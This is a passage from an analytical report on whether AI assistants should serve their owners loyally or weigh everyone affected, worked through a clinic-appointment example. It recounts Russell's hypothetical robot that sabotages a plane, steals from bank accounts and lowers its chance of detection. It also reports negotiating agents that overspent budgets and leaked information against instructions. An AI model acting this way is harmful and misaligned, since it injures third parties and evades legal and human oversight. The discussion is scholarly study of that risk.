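Defenders of loyal AI can accept that Cora matters and still say that looking after her is somebody else's job. Ana's assistant knows a lot about Ben and almost nothing about Cora, while the clinic can examine both of them. Courts divide the work in the same way, with a lawyer who argues only for each side and a judge who decides. The law also protects Cora if Ana's assistant lies, and she can have an assistant of her own.

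If each assistant serves its owner, something impartial has to decide between them, as a judge does in court. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), current technical standards let an AI agent reach a resource, pay for it, and prove its identity and past good behaviour. None of them settles who gets a resource that several agents want. A clinic can settle this by having a nurse rank patients by need, but if it takes the first request, the appointment goes to whoever has the fastest assistant.

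### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Ana's loyal assistant is directly aligned by definition.

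They illustrate the difference with a man who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and finds that it also makes them more politically polarised. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about. If he doesn't mind and leaves the same system running, it is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

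Economists call what he has done an externality, an effect on other people who have not agreed to it and are not compensated for it. A socially aligned system takes externalities into account, but it need not avoid them all. Korinek and Balwit discuss two companies whose AI systems compete for customers. Each company's system harms its rival, but society accepts competition that benefits consumers and obeys the law, so both systems can be socially aligned.

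What society wants is often unclear. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority voting can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arrow later proved that no reasonable method of combining people's rankings avoids such problems in general, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard, since people agree about many important choices even if they can't rank every pair of options. They call an AI system socially aligned if it never contradicts what people generally agree on.

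By this test, Ana's assistant may ask for the appointment but may not lie about Ben's temperature to get it. It also may not knowingly take an appointment that would save Cora's life, since nearly everyone agrees that saving a life comes before treating a mild illness. But society has no settled view on whether it may reserve places at six clinics and cancel five at the last minute, because few parents ever had the time to do that.

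If an operator were perfectly altruistic, the two kinds of alignment would coincide. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who is mistaken about what society prefers becomes a dictator. This helps the case for loyal AI, because an assistant that overruled Ana based on its own estimate of the public good could be mistaken in the same way, and would be deciding for far more people than any single altruist does.

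### Theft, loopholes and other people's robots

Russell rejects loyal AI on pages 215 to 217 of *Human Compatible*. In his example, Harriet has forgotten her twentieth anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general at about the same time, so her AI assistant, Robbie, delays the secretary-general's plane with a fake computer malfunction. Robbie would never consider this if Harriet were scrupulous. If she doesn't care about anyone else, he has no reason not to do it, and he might also steal from online bank accounts for her.

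One remedy is strict liability, which would make Harriet pay for whatever harm Robbie does, as most American states make owners pay when their dogs bite. Russell replies that Robbie would take care not to get caught. Suppose a theft gains Harriet 100 pounds and would cost her 1,000 if anyone traced it to her. The theft is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. If Robbie could cut that chance to 1 per cent, he would steal the money, and the penalty would have to rise above 10,000 pounds to stop him. Russell calls this an example of his loophole principle, roughly that people can't write rules that will constrain a very capable machine if it has a reason to get round them.

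Robbie could also do a great deal of harm without breaking the law. He would push in at the supermarket checkout, and he would walk past a man having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Russell thinks people mostly don't exploit gaps in the law, either because they understand the moral principles behind it or because they aren't clever enough to find the gaps. Neither would restrain loyal machines, so legislatures would need hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. Korinek and Balwit give a real example of the same difficulty. Governments once needed few legal limits on mass surveillance because watching people took so much labour, but AI can now do it with little labour.

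The economist Robin Hanson disagrees in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He says Russell seems to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot. Hanson argues that if nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for theft and queue-jumping and work together to discourage them, so smart robot servants would be no more of a problem than smart human servants.

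He also objects to Russell's own remedy for the Somalia problem, which was to give Robbie some loyalty to Harriet. Any extra weight on Harriet, he points out, could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. We can check this by writing the compromise as a formula. Let Ana's assistant maximise everyone's utility plus λ times its owner's:

objective = U(Ana) + U(Ben) + U(Cora) + λ × U(Ana)

Treating Ben adds 15 to the first three terms and 5λ to the last, so Cora gets the appointment only if she gains more than 15 + 5λ.

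| λ | Cora needs more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 100 | 515 |

The same objective can lead Robbie to steal. Suppose he can move some money from a stranger's account to Harriet's, and it would be worth 10 to either of them. He has a reason to move it if λ is above 0, but not if λ is 0. Real victims also suffer distress and inconvenience, so suppose the stranger loses 15 in total. Robbie then steals if 10 × (1 + λ) is more than 15, that is, if λ is above 0.5.

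Hanson is right that the compromise brings the problem back, though a small λ brings back only a little of it. A robot with a λ of 0.5 would never take something from a stranger that was worth twice as much to him as to Harriet, while a purely loyal robot would. But a small λ doesn't solve the problem it was meant for. In the example of the starving stranger, Robbie would stay home only if Harriet's weight was above 50. A robot with that weight would also steal something worth 50 to a stranger in order to give Harriet something worth 1.

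A commenter on Hanson's review argues that a machine could treat harming people differently from failing to help them, by measuring both against the way things already stand. For instance, Robbie could give a weight of 51 to Harriet's gains and to any loss he causes someone else, but only 1 to benefits he fails to provide to others. He would then cook Harriet's dinner and leave other people's money alone. This seems to be how most people think about human employees, and it handles both Russell's objection and the Somalia problem better than a single λ does. But the result depends on how things stood beforehand. Ana's assistant takes nothing from Cora by booking the free appointment if nobody had a claim on it, but the same booking is a loss to Cora if the clinic had promised it to her.

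Hanson's point about other people's robots is less convincing than his point about λ. Each loyal robot has a reason to protect its own owner's bank account, but catching thieves who rob strangers takes effort and mostly benefits the strangers. Robots might agree to share the work, as Hanson expects, but people without robots would have nothing to contribute. The comparison with human servants is also incomplete, because a secretary whom Harriet told to sabotage a plane might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, whereas a loyal AI would have no scruples beyond Harriet's. Finally, robots can restrain each other only if they are about equally capable.

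### How two loyal assistants can fail both their owners

Partiality can harm the people it is meant to help, as well as third parties. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described cases in which parents who each do the best they can for their own children leave all the children worse off.

Suppose Ana and another parent, Dan, each have a loyal assistant with an afternoon to spare. Each assistant can do something worth 10 to its owner's child or something worth 15 to the other child. Perhaps Ana's assistant has found a specialist better suited to Dan's daughter than to Ben, and Dan's has found one better suited to Ben.

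| | Dan's assistant helps Dan's daughter | Dan's assistant helps Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant helps Ben | Ben 10, daughter 10 | Ben 25, daughter 0 |
| Ana's assistant helps Dan's daughter | Ben 0, daughter 25 | Ben 15, daughter 15 |

Whatever Dan's assistant does, Ana's assistant adds 10 to Ben's total by helping him and nothing by helping Dan's daughter. The same is true of Dan's assistant, so each assistant helps its own owner's child, and both children end up with 10 when they could have had 15.

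The table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both do badly. Parfit's version is more troubling because nobody in it is selfish. He argued that this kind of failure doesn't refute a theory about how one person should rationally pursue her own interests, which is only for individuals, but does count against a morality, which is for everyone to follow. If parents all follow common-sense morality and their own children do worse as a result, that morality fails on its own terms, because it requires parents to care about how their children do. He concluded that it needs revising for such cases, so that each parent ought to help the other's child when enough other parents will do the same.

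A defender of partiality can answer that Ana controls only her own assistant. She owes Ben her best, and she can't do anything about Dan. This is a fair reply for a parent, but not for a company that sells the same assistant to both of them. The company chooses what both assistants do, and it can choose 10 for each child or 15. Ana and Dan would both want 15, even if neither cared about the other's child.

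The compromise objective avoids the failure only when λ is small. In the example of the two owners whose assistants each had a spare hour, helping Ben is worth 10 × (1.5 + 0.5λ) to Ana's assistant, and helping Dan's daughter is worth 15 × 1.5 = 22.5, so the assistant chooses Ben once λ is above 1.5.

### Could the assistants make a deal?

Assistants can escape the dilemma while staying loyal to their owners. Ana's assistant could offer to help Dan's daughter if Dan's assistant helps Ben. Both owners prefer 15 to 10, so both assistants should agree. Assistants might be better at this than parents, since they could search thousands of families for a suitable swap in the time it takes Ana to make one phone call.

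The deal has to be binding, because once Ben has his 15, Ana's assistant would rather not help Dan's daughter in return. It also has to benefit both sides. Suppose Ana's assistant could give Dan's daughter 40 instead of 15, while Dan's could give Ben only 8. Ana's assistant will refuse to swap, because Ben would get 8 instead of 10, so Dan's daughter loses the 40. Dan could pay Ana to agree to the swap if he had the money. An assistant that weighted everyone equally would have given the girl the 40 whether or not Dan could pay.

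Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, reach a related conclusion about AI agents in general. They model agent design as a game between the people who deploy the agents, and show that when every agent maximises its own side's utility, the result can be bad for everyone. They recommend mediation, in which somebody changes the rules of the interaction to steer it towards a better outcome. Such a mediator could hold Ana and Dan to their swap, but it would be useless if it served only one of them. A world of loyal assistants would therefore still need some machines or institutions that weren't loyal to anyone in particular.

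### What happens when agents bargain for people

Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents bargain on people's behalf. The experiments described here bear on whether Cora's own assistant could protect her, though none of them involves parents or theft.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, as estimated by a language model, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family played both roles against each other, across 50 products and five budget levels. Each negotiation lasted up to 30 rounds.

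To measure what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers took 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared, and used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline. When weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they got 9.5 per cent less on average, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, got 14 per cent less. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid about 2 per cent more, which is nearly 30,000 dollars at the average price of about 1.4 million dollars. The choice of seller's agent affected the price more than the choice of buyer's agent.

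Some of the agents also failed their own users. GPT-3.5 agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in about 6 per cent of cases, and the smallest Qwen model did so in about 12 per cent. Several agents revealed their budgets despite instructions not to unless necessary, and sellers then asked for more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets bargained less hard, even when instructed to get the lowest price. These are failures of direct alignment, and they hurt people who thought they had a loyal assistant. The models are now old, so newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

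Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a more realistic test with its own staff. In its *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had 100 dollars to spend and some belongings to sell. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted, and an agent then traded for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

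People with Opus did better than people with Haiku, completing about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got 2.68 dollars more than Haiku as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer, when the median price was 12 dollars. In two separate markets, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus was selling and 38 dollars when Haiku was, and Anthropic reports no other difference between the two sales.

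The people with Haiku seem not to have noticed that they were doing worse. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This was a small pilot in a friendly market, with volunteers who work for the company, and real sellers would probably press harder. Still, the result weakens Hanson's reply to Russell, because an owner who can't tell that her assistant is losing has no reason to complain or get a better one.

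The instructions that people give may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Some of Anthropic's participants wanted their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to be nice to their colleagues. The aggressive instructions made no significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices that the hard bargainers had asked for in their interviews. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write their own instructions for buying and selling agents, and compared the results with those of people bargaining directly. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, and varied systematically with who had written the instructions. The economists call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". According to *Agentic interactions* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, they suggest that it could become a new source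 of inequality.

The two results may be consistent, since Anthropic's interviews did part of the work that people in the other experiment had to do themselves. An assistant that asked good questions might help people who are bad at giving instructions. If so, some of the inequality between owners comes from how the assistant gathers their preferences, and a developer can improve that without making anyone's model more powerful.

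In a third experiment, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people, several language models and some custom statistical agents play the same multiplayer bargaining game. The statistical agents made aggressive offers that the others often rejected, but still gained the most. People and language models gained about the same overall, but the language models made cautious, generous offers, which other language models usually accepted. This is encouraging for Ana and Dan, whose assistants need to agree on a swap, but less so if Dan's assistant bargains aggressively.

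The evidence suggests that Cora's own assistant would help her, but that how much it helped would depend on how good it was compared with Ana's. That may still be an improvement on today, when a rich patient can pay someone to pursue a specialist for her. The gap between a good assistant and a mediocre one could be smaller than the gap between having a secretary and having nobody, but none of these experiments compared the two gaps.

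### Legal duties of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe similar duties to the people whose data they hold. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They want designers to minimise conflicts of interest between a system's users and its makers, and to make any remaining conflicts visible.

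These proposals protect Ana from her assistant's developer. They would forbid an assistant from sending her to a clinic in exchange for payment to the developer, and perhaps from flattering her to keep her subscribing. Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), doubted that such a duty could work for companies that make money from their users' attention, because the companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders. The objection is especially strong for an assistant funded by advertising.

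A duty of loyalty does much less for Cora, but it has limits that Russell's loyal robot lacks. A lawyer must not help a client commit fraud. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue for building AI agents that similarly refuse to break important laws, even when their principals order them to. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some rules directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. They point out that this can make bad behaviour easier to catch, since it is easier to check a lending program for bias than to check hundreds of loan officers.

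Russell would probably answer that a clever machine will find a way around any rule. His argument is strongest against penalties, which a machine that cares only about Harriet would try to avoid. A machine that was unwilling to break the law wouldn't steal, so it would have no theft to hide. But developers would have to succeed in training that unwillingness, and it wouldn't prevent the six clinic bookings or the queue at the supermarket, which are legal.

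American law also limits what Ana's assistant may do on her behalf. Pattison and colleagues report that in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the court seems to be moving towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the website as well as from its user. They propose instead that websites should normally have to admit authorised agents, and could restrict them only to prevent specific harms, by the least restrictive means. Agents would have to identify their purpose and the people they act for. This would help Cora too, because a clinic that knew the six bookings came from the same mother could cancel five of them straight away.

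If lawmakers copied the rules for lawyers, they would also have to decide what to do when the same company serves both sides. Two lawyers from the same firm generally can't represent opposing parties. In Anthropic's experiment, one Claude model acted for the buyer and another for the seller in every deal. A strict duty of loyalty would forbid this, and if most people end up using assistants from a few large developers, it would also forbid many of the deals they want to make.

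## The case for leaving out preferences about other people

Ana's loyal assistant ignores Cora because Ana does, and a scheduler that adds up everyone's utilities gives Ben the appointment because Ana loves him. Either way, Cora's chances depend on Ana's feelings. To prevent this, the scheduler could count only self-regarding preferences. It would then leave out Ana's 5 points for Ben's treatment, and Cora would get the appointment with 13 points to Ben's 10.

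People defend this proposal on two grounds. Some argue that it is unfair for a person to count for more because others love him. Others argue that some wishes about other people, such as the wish to see a neighbour suffer, deserve no weight. Only the first argument applies to Ana's love for Ben, because there is nothing wrong with a mother wanting her son to get well.

### Unfair weight

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument about unfair weight in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He imagined a state law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, an external one. A man who is pleased when Black applicants succeed, but more pleased when white applicants do, also has an external preference, though not a hostile one.

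Dworkin thought that utilitarianism appeals to people because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. If external preferences count, he argued, a person's chance of getting what he needs depends partly on the "respect or affection" that other members of the community have for him. He called this double counting.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out is undercounting, and the law professor Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, agrees with Dworkin's conclusion but thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because counting Ana's wish counts something twice only if we have already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

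Hart and Baker want each person to have an equal say in what happens, whereas Dworkin wants each person to have an equal claim to be helped. Dworkin's view seems better for the appointment, because Ana isn't asking for anything for herself, and if she fell ill, her illness would count as much as anyone's. Hart's seems better when a town is deciding whether to protect a forest, since many people who care about the forest will never visit it.

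### Bad content

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority who find it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority lives among them. If the majority is large enough, the sum of everyone's preferences could favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no real Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang answers that even weak preferences can outweigh the suffering if enough people hold them. If each victim loses 1,000 points and each persecutor gains 1, the total favours persecution once persecutors outnumber victims by more than 1,000 to one. Counting the persecutors' hatred at a hundredth of its strength only raises that ratio to 100,000 to one, so he would give it no weight at all. He adds that less extreme cases are quite realistic, as when xenophobia changes the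 outcome of a close decision about immigration.

Dworkin argued for giving preferences about other people no weight. A Nazi wants Jews to get less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarianism rests on the idea that everyone's preferences count equally, so a utilitarian who helps to satisfy the Nazi's wish acts on a view that contradicts her own theory. Chang thinks this excludes too much. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian would have to ignore the political preferences of everyone who isn't a utilitarian, including followers of John Rawls, who want society to do the best it can for its worst-off members. Chang also sees no contradiction in believing that a view is false and still giving weight to the people who hold it. But he points out that a utilitarian who did so would be taking an opinion poll, and might have to sacrifice some people's interests to theories she was trying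 to refute.

None of this gives us a reason to ignore Ana's preference. She loves Ben, but she doesn't believe he matters more than Cora. A scheduler that excluded only hateful preferences would therefore keep her 5 points and treat Ben rather than Cora, by 15 points to 13.

Harsanyi held both positions at different times. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. He still counted preferences based on affection, and expected most people's preferences to give extra weight to family and friends. Russell's plan to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy is similar. By the late 1980s Harsanyi had followed Dworkin and excluded all external preferences, including kind ones.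 His earlier view would send Ben to the clinic, and his later view would send Cora.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences. He proposed input filters, which exclude certain kinds of desire before the rest are added up. The alternative is to add up everything and then forbid certain results, as a bill of rights does. Rights would protect Williams's minority from removal but wouldn't help Cora, who has no right to an appointment that Ben could have instead.

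An input filter has to take account of why people want things, as an example of Amartya Sen's shows. Suppose a government either takes some money from a rich man and gives it to a poor one, or lets the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure, and each man's utility is the same in both cases. Anyone who looks only at the utilities must find the two outcomes equally good. Sen and Williams (1982) point out in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that a theory that values personal preferences above external ones has given up welfarism, the view that only people's utilities matter to how good an outcome is, and therefore utilitarianism too. A machine built on this proposal therefore couldn't work from a single score for each person. It might also be unable to learn from Ana's behaviour to separate her concern for herself from her concern for Ben.

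### What people want and what is good for them

If the clinic treats Ben, Ana's utility rises by 5 and her intrinsic well-being stays the same. Parfit gave an extreme example of this difference in *Reasons and Persons*. A man meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and he wants her to recover. They never meet again, and years later she is cured without his knowing. He got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that her cure made his life go better. Parfit therefore considered a theory on which a person's well-being depends only on her preferences about her own life.

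Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call self-regarding preferences of this kind "welfare preferences" and think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to them. They distinguish welfare preferences from all-things-considered preferences, which include a person's moral views, and from elicited preferences, which are whatever a training method collects. Suppose developers ask people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may be a fair way to estimate how much pleasure the chatbot would give, but it would be a poor way to decide whether anyone should build it, because the question invited people to ignore authors' rights.

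A machine that promotes well-being instead of satisfying preferences can overrule everyone it is trying to help. Suppose Ana cares twice as much about Ben's well-being as about her own, while Ben cares half as much about Ana's as about his own. The machine can improve both their lives by 6 points each, or Ben's alone by 11. It chooses the even split, because that adds 12 points of well-being in total instead of 11. The split raises Ana's utility by 6 + 2 × 6 = 18, but giving everything to Ben would have raised it by 2 × 11 = 22. Ben's utility rises by 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 with the split, but would have risen by 11. Both preferred the option the machine rejected, and the choice affected no one else.

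If the benefit is something they can pass on, such as money, the machine can give them 6 each, and Ana can hand her share to Ben, who then has 12. Both of them prefer that to the 11. A machine could often work like this, dividing things according to people's self-regarding claims and then letting them spend their shares on the people they love. This fails when Ana can't give her share away, for example if it is treatment for an illness that only she has.

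### Deriving the exclusion from liberty

Dworkin began with equality, while Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion from each person's right to decide about her own life. In his model, a social outcome is a list of what each person gets, such as a house or a course of treatment. People and society choose between gambles over these lists, following von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules.

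Mori assumes that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. Ana may want treatment for herself and for Ben, but if each person's chances stay the same, she doesn't mind whether they succeed together or separately. Her utility then splits into one part about her own outcome and another about everybody else's. A student who wants to attend the same school as her best friend violates this assumption, because we can't say how much she likes a school until we know where the friend is going.

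He then adds an axiom called individual sovereignty. If two gambles differ only in what may happen to Ana, society must rank them as Ana does, whatever others think of her choice. This strong requirement rules out compulsory seat belts. Even if a passenger and her government agree that an injury would be bad for her, the government must let her go without a belt if she prefers to take the risk.

Mori proves that society satisfies sovereignty if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, with positive weights. Roughly, if we hold everyone else's outcomes fixed, society must rank gambles over Ana's outcome as she does. Its utility must therefore be a positive multiple of her self-regarding utility, plus a term that doesn't depend on her outcome. The same holds for Ben and Cora, and only a weighted sum has this form for everyone at once.

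Sovereignty concerns only choices in which one person's prospects change, yet the theorem also settles choices in which several people compete. Someone could well believe that Ana should decide about her own seat belt and that her love for Ben matters when he and Cora need the same appointment. To hold both views, that person would have to deny that society must obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules. Many people already doubt that it must, because of cases like the coin toss for a single dose.

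The theorem also depends on being able to change one person's outcome while the others' stay the same. If three people must occupy exactly three houses, nobody can move without someone else moving, so sovereignty never applies and any social ranking of the allocations is allowed. If there is a fourth, empty house, the theorem holds again. So the theorem applies to the clinic if the scheduler may leave the appointment unfilled, but not if the scheduler must give it to either Ben or Cora.

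### Where the weights come from

Other-regarding preferences can still affect the weights in Mori's sum, and he proposes a way for them to do so. Whenever people make a sacrifice for others or choose between two charities, they compare one person's gain with another's. Mori uses these comparisons to put everyone on one scale. He assumes that each person cares at least slightly about everybody else, and judges other people's lives by those people's own tastes. If a₁ is the first person's caring factor for Ben, a₂ the second person's, and so on, with Ben's factor for himself included, then

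Ben's weight = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the caring factors. Mori proves that when there are at least three people, it is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. First, if everyone has the same preferences, society must have them too. Second, it must not matter who holds which preferences. Third, when a choice affects only some people, society must consider only how everyone feels about those people.

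To apply the rule to the clinic, we have to drop the assumption that Cora and the other two care nothing for each other. Suppose instead that their caring factors are 0.1.

| | For Ana | For Ben | For Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's caring factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben's caring factor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cora's caring factor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weight (geometric mean) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Ben's 10 points now come to about 3.7 and Cora's 13 to about 2.8, so Ben gets the appointment. Cora would need to gain more than 17.1 points to get it, compared with 13.3 if the scheduler simply added up everyone's full utilities. The gap grows as people care less about her. With factors of 0.01 in place of 0.1, she would need 36.8 under Mori's rule and 14.8 under the simple sum. Mori's rule leaves Ana's love out of the sum, but her love still affects the result through the weights, and its effect is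 larger than under the simple sum.

One great advantage of the rule is that it needs no external common scale for well-being. If we doubled all the numbers for Cora's well-being, everyone's caring factor for her would halve, and the scheduler would make the same decision.

Mori acknowledges that under this rule society will inherit people's prejudices, for instance if many people give less weight to a particular race or class, and that someone with a large family or many friends may count for more than someone without them. He notes that other methods share the problem, including scaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1. He suggests that if his theorem describes how real political systems weigh people against each other, the danger of prejudice is a reason to have courts and constitutions that don't respond directly to people's preferences.

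Because the rule multiplies, one ordinary bigot has little effect. In a population of 100, a person who cuts his caring factor for Cora to a tenth lowers her weight by about 2 per cent. If all 100 do the same, her weight falls to a tenth. But a single person could cause the same drop by claiming a caring factor of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a machine that used the rule would need some defence against extreme claims. A designer could avoid both problems by keeping Mori's weighted sum and giving everyone equal weight. She would then need another way to put people's preferences on a common scale, which is the problem in Russell's lollipop and airport lounge examples.

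Mori also has to give up the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer an option if everyone does. He describes a result by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio (2026), who keep that principle and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, any measure of social welfare that rises with each person's full utility depends almost entirely on what people want for others. This could happen because small concerns add up. If a million strangers each have a caring factor of 0.001 for Ben, their concern gives his well-being a weight of 1,000, while his own concern for himself adds 1. In a large society, then, we may have to choose between respecting what everyone wants overall and letting people's own interests decide.

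### When altruism makes no difference

Economists face the same problem in cost-benefit analysis, in which a government adds up what people would pay for a project and compares the total with its cost. If a flood barrier would protect Ben's house, the government has to decide whether to include what Ana would pay for his sake. Theodore Bergstrom showed in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2006) that under certain conditions it can leave that amount out.

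Suppose the barrier costs 120 pounds and is worth 100 to Ben. Ana cares half as much about his gains as about her own, so she would pay up to 50 for him to have it. Their combined valuation of 150 exceeds the cost, but whoever was going to pay for the barrier could do better by giving Ben 100 pounds in cash. He would be as well off as with the barrier, Ana would be as pleased for him, and 20 pounds would be left over. If the barrier cost only 80, Ben would gain by buying it himself and Ana would be glad. In both cases, counting only Ben's own valuation leads to the right decision.

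The argument assumes that people can transfer money and that Ana cares about Ben's well-being as he sees it. If she cares about his safety in particular, a gift of cash won't satisfy her, and her 50 pounds should count. Economists call this paternalistic altruism, and it may be common. Mori reports that Jacobsson and colleagues (2007) found in an experiment that people preferred to give others a health treatment rather than cash.

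Suppose Ben would pay 100 pounds for the clinic appointment, Cora would pay 130, and Ana would add 50 for Ben to have it. With Ana included, Ben wins by 150 to 130. But if Cora took the appointment and paid Ben 115 pounds, she would be 15 pounds better off than without it, and Ben would be 15 pounds better off than if he had it. Ana would be happier too, as long as she cared about Ben's well-being in general. Clinics don't usually let patients do this. If Cora gets the appointment and Ben gets nothing, Ana suffers a real loss, and Bergstrom's result gives no reason to ignore it. Any reason to ignore it would have to be fairness, as Dworkin thought.

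### What the subtraction takes away

The proposal assumes that we can subtract Ana's concern for Ben and be left with her own well-being. But Ben's recovery would also improve Ana's own life. Cora leads by only 3 points, so if that improvement were worth 4, Ben would win 14 to 13 even if we counted no external preferences. Cora would again lose because nobody's life depends on hers in this way.

Some of what Ana stands to lose may not be an effect of Ben's illness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a parent's concern for a child as constitutive of the parent's preferences, meaning that it is part of them and not just an outside influence. Parfit makes a related point about well-being. He imagines a man who tries to give his children a good start in life and then goes into exile, where he will never hear of them again. If their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them,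 he has failed at something he strongly wanted to do with his own life. This is bad for him even on a theory that counts only preferences about one's own life. So a preference about a child can also be a preference about oneself.

A designer could count only experiences, which would include Ana's fear and lost sleep but not her wish for Ben to recover. Chang thinks Dworkin may need a definition like this, because if satisfying an external preference counted as a benefit to the person who held it, every external preference would also be a personal one. But the majority in Williams's example have unpleasant experiences too, and a scheduler that counted Ana's distress would have to count theirs. Williams suggested ignoring any distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. The scheduler would then still count Ana's fear for Ben, but it might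 also count the distress of a man who has no views about his neighbours and simply can't stand them.

Another objection is that the proposal discards what people care about most. Many parents would give up nearly anything of their own for their children, and a machine that ignored this would misunderstand what they want. The best reply is that Ben's interests still count in full. Ana's love just doesn't give them extra weight, which makes a difference when Ben is competing with somebody else. The scheduler can also use her preferences as evidence of what Ben needs, without counting them as a separate claim. If he is too young to describe his symptoms, it should listen closely to his mother, because she knows better than anyone how ill he is.

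This reply works less well for people whose concerns don't match anybody's self-regarding preferences. A woman who has spent her life trying to save a dying language may want it to survive more than she wants any comfort for herself. If its last speakers are indifferent, a sum of self-regarding preferences counts her cause only for the pleasure it brings her.

Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, argues for counting what people want for others. An economist, he objects to the usual assumption in his field that people care only about their own circumstances. Experiments have found many kinds of concern for other people, and the idea of utility allows for them. He argues that economists who leave such concerns out substitute their own values for the public's. He accepts that some people will want more inequality, or discrimination against groups they dislike, and holds that a utilitarian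 sum can handle any mixture of affection and hostility. This approach takes people's preferences as they are, but it lets the majority's feelings determine how Williams's minority is treated.

Manski quotes another economist, Marc Fleurbaey, who says economists usually ignore altruism and jealousy so that the distribution of resources won't depend on who happens to be liked or disliked. Manski treats this as a way of simplifying the analysis, but Fleurbaey's reason is also very close to Dworkin's argument about fairness. Manski wants to leave such decisions to the public, but he recognises that people also disagree about how to combine their preferences, so a planner who asked them would still need some method of combining their answers.

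Dworkin's argument applies to a machine that has to divide something between people, as the clinic's scheduler does. It would make little sense for an assistant that acts for one person. If Ana asked her assistant to find Ben a doctor and it counted only her preferences about her own life, it would ignore her wish to help him and might do something for her instead.

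## The case for rules of the assistant's role instead of preferences

Ignoring preferences about other people would suit the clinic's scheduler but make Ana's assistant useless to her. An obvious explanation is that the two systems have different jobs. People expect a judge to treat both sides alike and a lawyer to take one side, and they may reasonably expect different things of a scheduler and an assistant. On this view, a machine should follow the standards of its role and give weight to people's preferences only as far as that role calls for it.

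Many supporters of the view also doubt that preferences are the right way to describe love. So far, this report has represented Ana's love for Ben as a caring factor of 0.5, which measures how strongly she wants his life to go well. But Ben is her son, and this seems to give her a reason to look after him regardless of how strong her feelings are.

### Ties as reasons

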